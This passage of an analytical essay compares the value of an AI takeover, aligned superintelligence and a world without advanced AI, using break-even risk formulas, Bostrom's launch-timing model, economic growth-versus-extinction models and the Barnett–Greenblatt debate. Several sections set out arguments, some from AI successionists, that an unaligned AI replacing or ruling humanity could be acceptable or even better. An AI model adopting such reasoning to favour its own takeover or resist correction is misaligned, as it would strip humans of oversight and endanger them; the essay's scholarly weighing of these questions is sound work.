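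He acknowledges that the tools could help somebody make chemical weapons, put huge numbers of people out of work, and produce entertainment so well fitted to each viewer that it becomes addictive. When he asks whether society could manage all this, he answers "a clear...maybe".

It may also be hard to keep the gates closed. Aguirre admits that trying hard to increase any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system might be easy to make autonomous. In 2024 he drew the line at systems significantly beyond that year's frontier, and the agents of late 2026 are well past that line. Closing the gates now would mean either allowing more powerful systems than he wanted or giving up some that people already use.

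His proposal would give up even less if superintelligence wouldn't do much good anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, disputes that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different abilities, and each does well enough in its own surroundings. Problems like climate change persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people to stop acting in their own short-term interest. There may be no solution that would work in time with the available resources and be morally acceptable to everybody. The chapter adds that an AI clever enough to find such a solution would need a lot of freedom to set its own goals, and might then set goals that are bad for us.

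That is a good reason not to count on superintelligence to fix the climate, and certainly not to burn more fuel now in the hope that it will. Aguirre suggests that tools could also help with such problems, by modelling people's incentives and helping them make commitments they can trust. But the chapter's argument has less force over the very long run, because a superintelligence that never solved climate politics could still build starships. The chapter also suggests that superintelligence may be a long way off, but its evidence, the weaknesses of earlier language models, is now out of date.

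### Would never building it be a catastrophe?

Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest possible control over nature. A society that never built superintelligence would almost certainly fall short of that. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". The New American's *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction* quotes this sentence as evidence of a plan to replace us with a new species, though it is only a warning against never changing.

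"For ever" is a demanding condition, because Earth should stay habitable for something like 500 million years. Many people in the seventeenth century accepted slavery and witch trials, and their descendants took a few hundred years to reject both. If people took a hundred times as long, say 30,000 years, to see that a ban on superintelligence was a mistake, that would be 0.006% of the time available. A dictatorship of the kind Soares fears could keep the ban in place for much longer, particularly with good surveillance tools.

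In Keep The Future Human's *The choice before us*, Aguirre wants to hold AI at about human level, but says people could still decide to go further after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. The delay has no end date, so the charge of permanent stagnation applies only if the delay never ends. Someone who thinks a happy, free humanity on Earth is already close to the best possible future would reject the charge altogether.

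Even if never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, an AI takeover usually would be one too, so we can't use that label to decide which is worse.

### Three views of extinction

Philosophers who study human extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as a person might dread dying but not mind being dead. Their views fall into three groups, with different implications for how a takeover compares with humanity's survival.

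On an equivalence view, the badness of extinction is equivalent to the badness of the process, so extinction is bad only to the extent that the process makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. On this view, an AI that killed eight billion people would cause a catastrophe that no number of happy machines afterwards could make up for. But suppose the AI used honest arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, and the last people died about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would object only if those last generations were miserable, which they might well be. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would despair if we knew that humanity was about to end, and would stop caring about much of what gives our lives value.

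On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of everything that will never happen. Derek Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to peaceful extinction, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

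People who hold further-loss views can still disagree about a takeover, since they disagree about what would be lost. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. If an AI met either definition, it could kill every member of our species without making "humanity" extinct. Scheffler cares about particular human things, such as family celebrations, graceful dancing and hilarious jokes, and a takeover that killed everyone would end all of these. Someone who mainly wants science completed might be less upset, since an AI could complete it.

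Pro-extinctionists think extinction would be better than carrying on. David Benatar, for example, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad when nobody misses it. Nearly all pro-extinctionists condemn killing people to bring extinction about, and Benatar accepts it only if people stop having children. Even setting the killing aside, they needn't prefer a takeover, because it doesn't leave an empty universe. If the AI filled its factories with suffering workers, there could be far more misery than humans ever caused. Those who want humans gone for the sake of wildlife would also object to an AI that boiled the oceans.

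### Welcoming a successor

Some people would be glad to see AI replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists and describes a symposium they held in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and experience kinds of bliss and value we can't imagine, we should consider letting it.

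The idea is older than today's AI companies. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an earlier writer's hope that AIs, "the children of our minds", would flourish after us, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that succession is inevitable and we shouldn't resist it. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Many people took him to mean that AI should replace us, according to the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

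Sutton's claim of inevitability, even if true, wouldn't make the outcome good. Aguirre rejects the claim, calling it "a choice masquerading as fate". Faggella's argument is about value, so it bears more directly on the ranking. According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This is close to Christiano's idea of a good successor. An AI that turned the galaxies into squiggles wouldn't meet Faggella's definition, so someone could agree with him about worthy successors and still rank most takeovers below a world without advanced AI.

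Not all successionists require so much of a successor. At the New York event, a researcher from a major AI company said that he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. By that standard, even a squiggle maximiser would be an acceptable successor if it had been trained on enough human writing. Vox also reports that successionists object to aligning AI with human values, so they need another way to ensure that the successor is worthy of replacing humanity.

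In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) disagrees with the case for AI succession, which he once believed. He still finds parts of it compelling and sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. That seems right, but it only shows that a worthy successor is possible. People could also want such a successor without holding any theory of cosmic value. After decades of living with a wise and compassionate AI, they might prefer that it inherit the world instead of any children they might have had.

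Vox reporter Sigal Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". On this view, people are entitled to favour their own survival. But it doesn't show that a civilisation of conscious AIs would be worthless, since those AIs could be just as valuable to themselves. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* goes further and treats being human as a moral good in addition to happiness. The people in *Brave New World* are extremely happy, but we still think of it as a dystopia because they have lost human relationships and ways of living. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, makes the related complaint that talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what matters most about being human. Anyone who accepts this will rank a human future above a blissful machine one, even if the machine future contains more happiness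 overall.

Another criticism concerns why people believe in succession. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) argues that people who build a technology they consider dangerous feel a painful conflict, and are drawn to any story in which they are heroes and the future is good. This may well explain why the idea appeals to people in AI companies, but it can't show whether the idea is true. Kulveit thinks the same conflict also makes much more common beliefs attractive, such as that it's better if the good guys build the technology first.

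In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the word "successionism", pointing out that many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of AIs displacing us but hope to become digital beings themselves. Some of them say ordinary humans could live alongside these posthumans. Torres finds that totally implausible, because we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. If Torres is right, someone who values *Homo sapiens* for its own sake might prefer a world without advanced AI even to an aligned superintelligence.

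Handing control to a benevolent AI is a different proposal from an unaligned takeover, though people often discuss the two together. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule us permanently and called this "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Those supporters have in mind an AI with good values, so the figure doesn't measure support for an unaligned takeover.

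### When would a takeover be the better outcome?

For an impartial person who adds up value across the universe, we can extend the earlier comparison with aliens. Let p be the chance that humans without superintelligence eventually settle the reachable universe, and h the value they would get from each unit of resources. If they don't settle it, aliens get s·a from each unit on average, as before. An AI that gets u does better than a world without advanced AI only if

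u > p·h + (1 − p)·s·a.

Life on Earth itself is too small to include. The table sets h at 0.3, within the range implied by Soares's odds, and shows the value the AI has to exceed.

| Chance that humans settle the stars | No aliens | Aliens reach 70%, worth 0.05 | Aliens reach 70%, worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.255 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.219 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.211 |

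An AI that creates good experiences only as a by-product scores 0.001, below every entry in the table. An AI that devotes half its resources to reasonably happy minds scores 0.05, which is above the entries only where humans are unlikely to leave Earth and aliens are absent or would create little value. But Christiano guesses that unaligned AI might recover a quarter of the value at stake, which would put its score near 0.25, and Greenblatt's figures come to about 0.22 with acausal trade included. Taken at face value, both scores are higher than every entry except the one at the top right.

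This surprising result depends on pairing a hopeful view of AI with Soares's fairly low score for humans. Anyone who expects machines built by strangers to achieve a quarter of what is possible would probably expect more than 0.3 from our own descendants. If h is 0.6 and the odds of settlement are even, the AI would have to score above 0.3 for a takeover to be better, even if there were no aliens. Humans could also take part in acausal trade, which would cancel some of the advantage in Greenblatt's figure.

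The calculation also assumes that value keeps growing with resources. If value levels off early enough, a good future on Earth would be better than nearly any takeover. For someone who gives overriding weight to suffering, a low chance of space settlement counts in favour of the world without advanced AI, because humans who never leave Earth can't spread suffering to other galaxies. This would not hold if aliens settled that space instead and caused more suffering than the AI would have.

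So someone would prefer a takeover to a world without advanced AI only if they expected a fair amount of good from unaligned AI, little from aliens, and very little from humans left to themselves. Bach holds roughly these views. Soares, who has published the most detailed odds, expects almost no good from misaligned AI and quite a lot from humans if aliens stay away.

The ban would also have to be permanent. If there were a 10% chance that a later generation would lift it and build an aligned superintelligence worth 0.8, that chance alone would add about 0.08 to the value of a ban today, which is more than the happier of the two AIs above could achieve.

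## How much takeover risk is aligned superintelligence worth?

Suppose for a moment that people could only build superintelligence now or never build it. Call the value of aligned superintelligence A, the value of an AI takeover U, the value of a world without advanced AI N, and the probability of takeover p. Building has an expected value of (1 − p)·A + p·U, which is the same as A − p·(A − U). This is higher than N when

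p < (A − N) ÷ (A − U),

as long as A is greater than U. The right-hand side is the break-even risk. It divides what success would add to a world without advanced AI by the whole distance between success and failure.

In the table, A is 1. The first two figures for N come from Soares's odds and the generous set of values, with and without aliens who eventually take over.

| N | U | Break-even risk | Who might hold this view |
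|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 88% | Someone who expects aliens to displace unaided humans, and nothing of value from misaligned AI |
| 0.48 | 0 | 52% | Someone who agrees about misaligned AI but thinks we are alone |
| 0.12 | −0.5 | 59% | Someone who expects a takeover to cause vast suffering, or gives suffering extra weight |
| 0.12 | 0.5 | above 100% | Someone who expects unaligned AI to achieve half of what is possible |

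In the last row, the formula gives 176%. Even a guaranteed takeover, valued at 0.5, would be better than never building superintelligence, valued at 0.12, so no level of risk could make a permanent ban the better choice.

All four rows assume that successful alignment achieves the best feasible future. If competing groups with well-aligned AI would waste half of that future's value, A drops to 0.5. The break-even risk then falls from 88% to 76% in the first row, but from 52% to 4% in the second. For someone who expects humanity to do well without superintelligence, doubt about what alignment would achieve can therefore matter as much as the likelihood of a takeover, which is what people mostly argue about.

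### Waiting is a further option

If the break-even risk is 88%, building superintelligence now at a 50% risk of takeover is better than never building it. That doesn't justify building it now, because people could also build it later. Suppose a delay would cut the takeover risk from 50% to 20% but lose 1% of the future's value. If a takeover is worth nothing, building now has an expected value of 0.50 and waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79. Waiting would be better even if the delay lost a third of the future's value.

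Waiting also makes sense for the person in the last row of the table. With U at 0.5, building now scores 0.75 and waiting scores 0.89. The advantage of waiting shrinks as U gets closer to A. This is one reason Matthew Barnett, who thinks unaligned AI might be about as valuable as aligned AI, is less keen on pauses.

How long should people wait? For someone who cares about the long-term future, the main cost of delay is that something else might destroy civilisation first. Binder's 2021 forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these two dangers against each other. If other catastrophes have a yearly probability h, and safety work reduces the takeover risk at a yearly rate r, then the chance of getting through both is highest if people launch when the takeover risk has fallen to

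h ÷ (h + r).

Toby Ord's estimate of a one in fifteen chance per century of catastrophe from causes other than unaligned AI makes h about 0.0007. If safety work cuts the takeover risk by 10% each year, people should launch superintelligence once the risk falls below 0.7%, which takes about 41 years from a starting risk of 50%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 6%, after two centuries. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept a higher one.

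These figures assume that someone can pause AI development and later resume it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move to less careful developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent if each new group of decision-makers prefers to leave the launch to the next. In the example above, with N at 0.12, waiting remains better than building now unless the chance of a permanent halt exceeds 43%.

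One reader thought many items on the list were strawmen. For instance, the worry about pausing too early may have been reasonable in 2023 but seemed unlikely to apply in 2026. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that current leads are a few months long.

Competition makes longer waits difficult. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, and its failure would kill everyone, a developer who stops faces the same danger but gives up the benefits of building it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a race can continue even as the risk of catastrophe grows.

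### What do people alive today stand to gain?

Delay is much worse on a person-affecting view, because people die while they wait. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom works out the best launch date for people who already exist, leaving out future generations, aliens and the welfare of machines.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence might develop medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If failure kills everyone immediately, then A is 1,400, N is 40 and U is 0, and the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

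A takeover also might not kill everyone. If it killed half of people, as Ryan Greenblatt expects on average, and the rest lived their normal 40 years, U would be 20 and the break-even takeover risk would be almost 99%. If the survivors also got 1,400 years, building superintelligence would be better than never building it, whatever the takeover risk.

But again, the 97% is only a comparison with never building. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work reduces the risk by the same percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year of other causes. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should stop waiting when the risk falls to

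(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the death rate today (0.025), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table gives this stopping point along with Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
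| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(Bostrom's own table also has 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. This looks like a slip, since his formula gives about 31.)

The two moral views give very different answers in the second row, where the risk falls by 1% a year. Someone who counts only living people would launch at a 69% chance of killing everybody, because most people alive today would die of old age before the risk fell much. Someone who cares about the long-term future would wait until the risk fell to about 6%.

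Bostrom also tried other assumptions about what people want, which can change the best wait by decades even when the facts about AI stay the same. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait in the basic model is zero. It rises to 29 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, because the distant centuries of extra life then count for little. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero. With both of these assumptions, it becomes 4.4 years if extra years also matter less to people who already expect many.

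Safety progress may not be steady either. Bostrom expects a burst of it once researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause once the system exists is then 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If such a system were five years away and people could speed up its arrival, the best choice in many versions of the model would be to do so and then pause.

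In practice, nobody would know the risk exactly. Bostrom added safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass each test four times out of five. The best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. These rather weak tests improve the expected outcome by less than 4% in each of his eight scenarios, and they help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

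The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer launch, so they should generally want an earlier one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore makes the best date earlier.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care about what happens after them, as well as about long and pleasant lives for themselves and others alive today. He suspects that if you asked someone what chance of an AI apocalypse they'd accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they wouldn't answer 95%, or even 1%. He thinks developers should get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

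Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong. He doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth studying separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity goes extinct.

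The critic's distinction changes the results substantially. Another reader of Bostrom's paper changed the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change moves the best launch time from 9.4 years to about 20 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Several readers complained that death is the worst possible result in the model. People who controlled an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, or an AI that was almost aligned might do something equally bad. If every failure led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. If those years were five times as bad, it would fall to 16%. One reader replied that masters would have no economic use for human servants once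 machines were better at everything, but a sadist could still keep them out of cruelty.

People might also live longer without superintelligence, because ordinary medical research might slow ageing or cryonics might preserve them until somebody can revive them. If this raised life expectancy from 40 years to 400, the break-even risk would be 71%. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He tested a sharp fall in the death rate as a special case, but one reader said he should have estimated its probability and included it in the main model.

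Other readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, but raising it to a million years moves the stopping point only from 18.6% to 19.2% when the risk falls by 10% a year. This contradicts one reader's claim that a million years would have produced "launch immediately" for all but extreme settings. Once the life on offer is much longer than a normal one, lengthening it further hardly affects the launch date, because people mainly want the best chance of surviving to enjoy it.

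Averaging life expectancy across people is harder to defend. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can mean the expected share of people who die. Then killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because it raises the average from 40 years to 56. So a higher average isn't enough to make a launch acceptable.

### Growth against extinction

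Bostrom's model measures the benefits mostly in years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) starts with wealth and asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth.

In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use also carries a 1% risk of extinction. He chose both figures for illustration. People should keep using the AI until another year's risk costs them more than another year's growth is worth. This happens when

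value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side is about 6. The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How rich that is depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life then rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, since e⁴ is about 55. With consumption growing at 10% a year, this takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in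 three.

At a yearly risk of 2%, the right-hand side is 5. That is already below 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. A small change in the yearly risk, which nobody can measure, therefore changes the answer from 40 years of use to none.

Economists often assume that people care less about additional wealth than log utility implies, which means a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. On Jones's figures, that ceiling is 7, and wellbeing today is 6. In that case, consumption has to rise by only 57% before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That increase would take 4.5 years and involve a 4% risk of extinction.

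In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, at the start, and AI can lengthen people's lives. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
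| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption isn't worth much risk if wellbeing has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, it raises wellbeing from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14.3%. Ordinary growth would have closed part of that gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives change the result because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. In Jones's words, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If people live twice as long with AI and each year is equally good, the future contains twice as much life, so a planner who weights all years equally would accept up to a 50% chance of losing everything to get it.

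Caring more about the future can increase or reduce the acceptable risk. Jones lowered the rate at which his planner discounts future years, keeping risk aversion at 2 and consumption infinite. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, this change reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner valued. If AI also lowers the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The lower death rate makes the future with AI count for about eleven times as much as the future without it, so the planner would accept a 10-in-11 chance of extinction. This result assumes that only AI can lower the death rate.

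Jones warns that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people would be more cautious about extinction. He also leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden added that option in a forum post about Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code for calculating the best length of a pause. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

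### A tolerable risk of one in 100,000?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a related model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a far more cautious conclusion. They use "AI takeover" for any situation in which AI makes the important decisions and humans can't interfere, even if the AI serves people perfectly. They expect truly explosive growth only after such a takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down.

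The AI may be misaligned from the start, or it may start out aligned and later go wrong without letting anyone correct it. If each failure has a 10% chance, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The p in the break-even formula should therefore include failures that happen long after an apparently successful launch.

Their main case compares growth of 30% a year with AI to 1.75% without it, and discounts the future at 3% a year. With log utility, a planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction. Under other growth and discount rates, the acceptable risk ranges from about 5% to 91%. With a risk aversion of 2, which they consider realistic, it is about one in 100,000.

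Jones used the same risk aversion and got 5–7%. The difference comes almost entirely from the level of consumption at which life is no better than death in each model. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 2, people would already have all but 1/47,000 of the greatest possible wellbeing, so AI could add almost nothing. Their results also imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones used 6 years, based on what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. Growiec and Prettner's estimate of one in 100,000 is therefore poor evidence about how much risk moderately cautious people would accept.

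Their results for log utility don't have this problem and still support spending a lot on safety. A planner certain to get a perfectly aligned AI would give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption every year rather than accept a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because if consumption grows by 30% a year, people would be back where they started in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with actual spending on AI safety, which they put at close to zero percent of world output.

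### How high is the risk now?

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, gave several estimates that November. They measure different things.

- He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- He puts the chance of a takeover within three years near 50%, but only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
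- He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This comes from a summary of his interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and it concerns what AI could do, whether or not it tries.

He also told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This claim ranks an AI accident above other causes of death but doesn't give its probability.

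Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require deaths. On Greenblatt's figures, a 10% risk of takeover would mean about a 2.5% risk of human extinction and a 5% risk of death for the average person. Growiec and Prettner's collection of expert estimates from early 2025 ranges from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky, but these are estimates of the risk of human extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with Christiano's.

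The p in the break-even formula is the probability of takeover if people build superintelligence, and none of these figures matches it exactly. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that a takeover next year would require the kind of system Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of existing by then. Dividing his 10% chance of takeover by one third gives 30%. The true figure could be higher, since a system that appears next year might take over later, or lower if his 10% allows for some slowing down.

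Both 30% and 50% are below the break-even risk in every row of the first table, though 50% is only just below the 52% for someone who thinks we are alone. Someone who accepted those values and had to choose between building now and never building would build now. According to Patel's summary, Christiano instead argues that the companies should pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If China stole a superintelligence halfway through its development, the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

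## Is aligned superintelligence clearly better than unaligned?

The break-even formula works only if aligned superintelligence (A) is worth more than an AI takeover (U). If the two were equally good, the probability of takeover wouldn't matter, and the only question would be whether both were better than never building superintelligence. People who argue for alignment usually assume that A is much larger than U. Matthew Barnett argues that this is far from obvious for a total utilitarian.

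### The case for indifference

Barnett's 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, starts from the premise that total utilitarians are impartial about whose preferences are satisfied. Alignment gives AIs preferences that match human ones. But AIs would presumably satisfy their preferences with or without alignment, so a total utilitarian has no obvious reason to care whether those preferences match human ones.

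Alignment would still matter to a utilitarian if it led to more conscious beings with good lives. Barnett considers two ways this could happen. Aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other conscious beings.

Barnett finds little reason to expect aligned and unaligned AIs to differ in consciousness. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Aligned and unaligned AIs would also share most of their training. Nor does Barnett see why a person's desire for a luxury watch is worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and either might feel satisfied when they got what they wanted.

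Few humans are total utilitarians, and when people bring other conscious beings into existence, Barnett says, they mostly want to use them, as farmers do when they raise animals for meat. Some common human preferences even conflict with utilitarian goals. For example, most people want to keep wild habitats natural, whereas an AI that didn't care about nature might cover them with data centres full of happy minds.

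His remaining premise, which he defended in an earlier essay, is that people would use aligned AI mostly for their own benefit. In 2019 a typical American household spent about 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity, and nearly all the rest on itself. Barnett expects aligned AIs to be servants that make their owners enormously richer, and he doesn't think wealth makes people selfless. A company could sell an AI that worked for the good of all sentient beings, but customers would rather buy one that worked for them. Most people also eat meat, even though many dislike the suffering it causes. If AIs worked better when they could suffer, he thinks their owners might tolerate that too.

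On this account, the aligned future is a vast consumer economy in which conscious minds are mostly a by-product, and the unaligned future might be much the same. Barnett concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian. In the comments, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful by utilitarian standards at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%. He reaches different conclusions for two other moral views.

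| Moral view | Is alignment valuable? | Is delaying advanced AI valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with a long-term focus | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, and plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Yes, in almost any scenario | Yes, if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| Helping people alive now or soon | Yes, in almost any scenario | Probably not, if the risk of extinction or something similar is below one in three |

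The middle row describes people who value the survival of the species in addition to the lives of its members. Barnett says such a person could accept a hundred-year delay to a cure for ageing, and billions of early deaths, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. He rejects this view as a prejudice in favour of one species. He finds the other two views more convincing, so he supports useful alignment work but opposes long pauses.

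The one-in-three figure in the bottom row comes from Jones's model with log utility. Jones's more cautious planners accept a risk that large only if AI also lengthens lives.

Barnett later gave an example of how a pause could do more harm than good. In it, AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve that risk. If AI medicine would otherwise have saved the 68 million people who die each year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the population, to reduce the risk by one percentage point. The person he was arguing with agreed that this would not be worth it if future lives counted for nothing, but expected a pause to reduce the risk by much more.

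### Would by-products outweigh deliberate good?

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Barnett that he expects almost all the value of the future to come from beings who deliberately try to create it, rather than from by-products of other economic activity. A computer running the best possible lives could produce far more welfare than the same computer would as a by-product of designing watches, so even a small share of resources devoted to such lives could outweigh all the by-products.

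We can test this with Barnett's own figure. Suppose humans spend 3% of their resources on creating the best possible lives and consume the other 97%. Consumption also produces some welfare, at a fraction e of the best possible rate. The future is then worth

0.03 + 0.97·e.

An unaligned AI that spends everything on consumption, with the same by-products, scores e. If e is 0.5, human control scores 0.515 and AI control 0.5, so the two are nearly equal, as Barnett suggests. If e is 0.01, human control scores about 0.04 and AI control 0.01. The result depends on how efficiently ordinary consumption produces welfare, and it assumes that the AI has no altruistic projects.

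Greenblatt thinks humans would go beyond 3%. If they stay in control, he expects more than half of the resources of other galaxies to go to whatever people would choose after careful, altruistic reflection. People would live far longer, become much cleverer and take advice from even cleverer minds, so how they spend money now is a poor guide to what they'd want after a million years.

Trade could also help. Suppose 90% of people (weighted by wealth) mainly want status, and 10% want to use computers to create good lives. Those who want status might compete for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, which are valuable largely because they are scarce. The other 10% could then buy most of the galaxies' computing power cheaply. This would fail if owning computers became a status symbol, which Greenblatt considers unlikely.

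Barnett answered that selfish happiness is worth as much as any other kind, so an AI that gives itself intense pleasure adds as much welfare as one that gives the same pleasure to somebody else. Greenblatt didn't dispute this, but pointed out that selfish beings have little reason to make more beings, and that about ten billion humans, however pampered, would use the resources of billions of galaxies very inefficiently. Barnett turned this into a further argument for unaligned AIs, since there might be far more of them, each consuming less. Greenblatt wasn't convinced that AIs would be more numerous, or that they would care about their own experiences at all. He expected today's training methods to make them want particular outcomes in the world.

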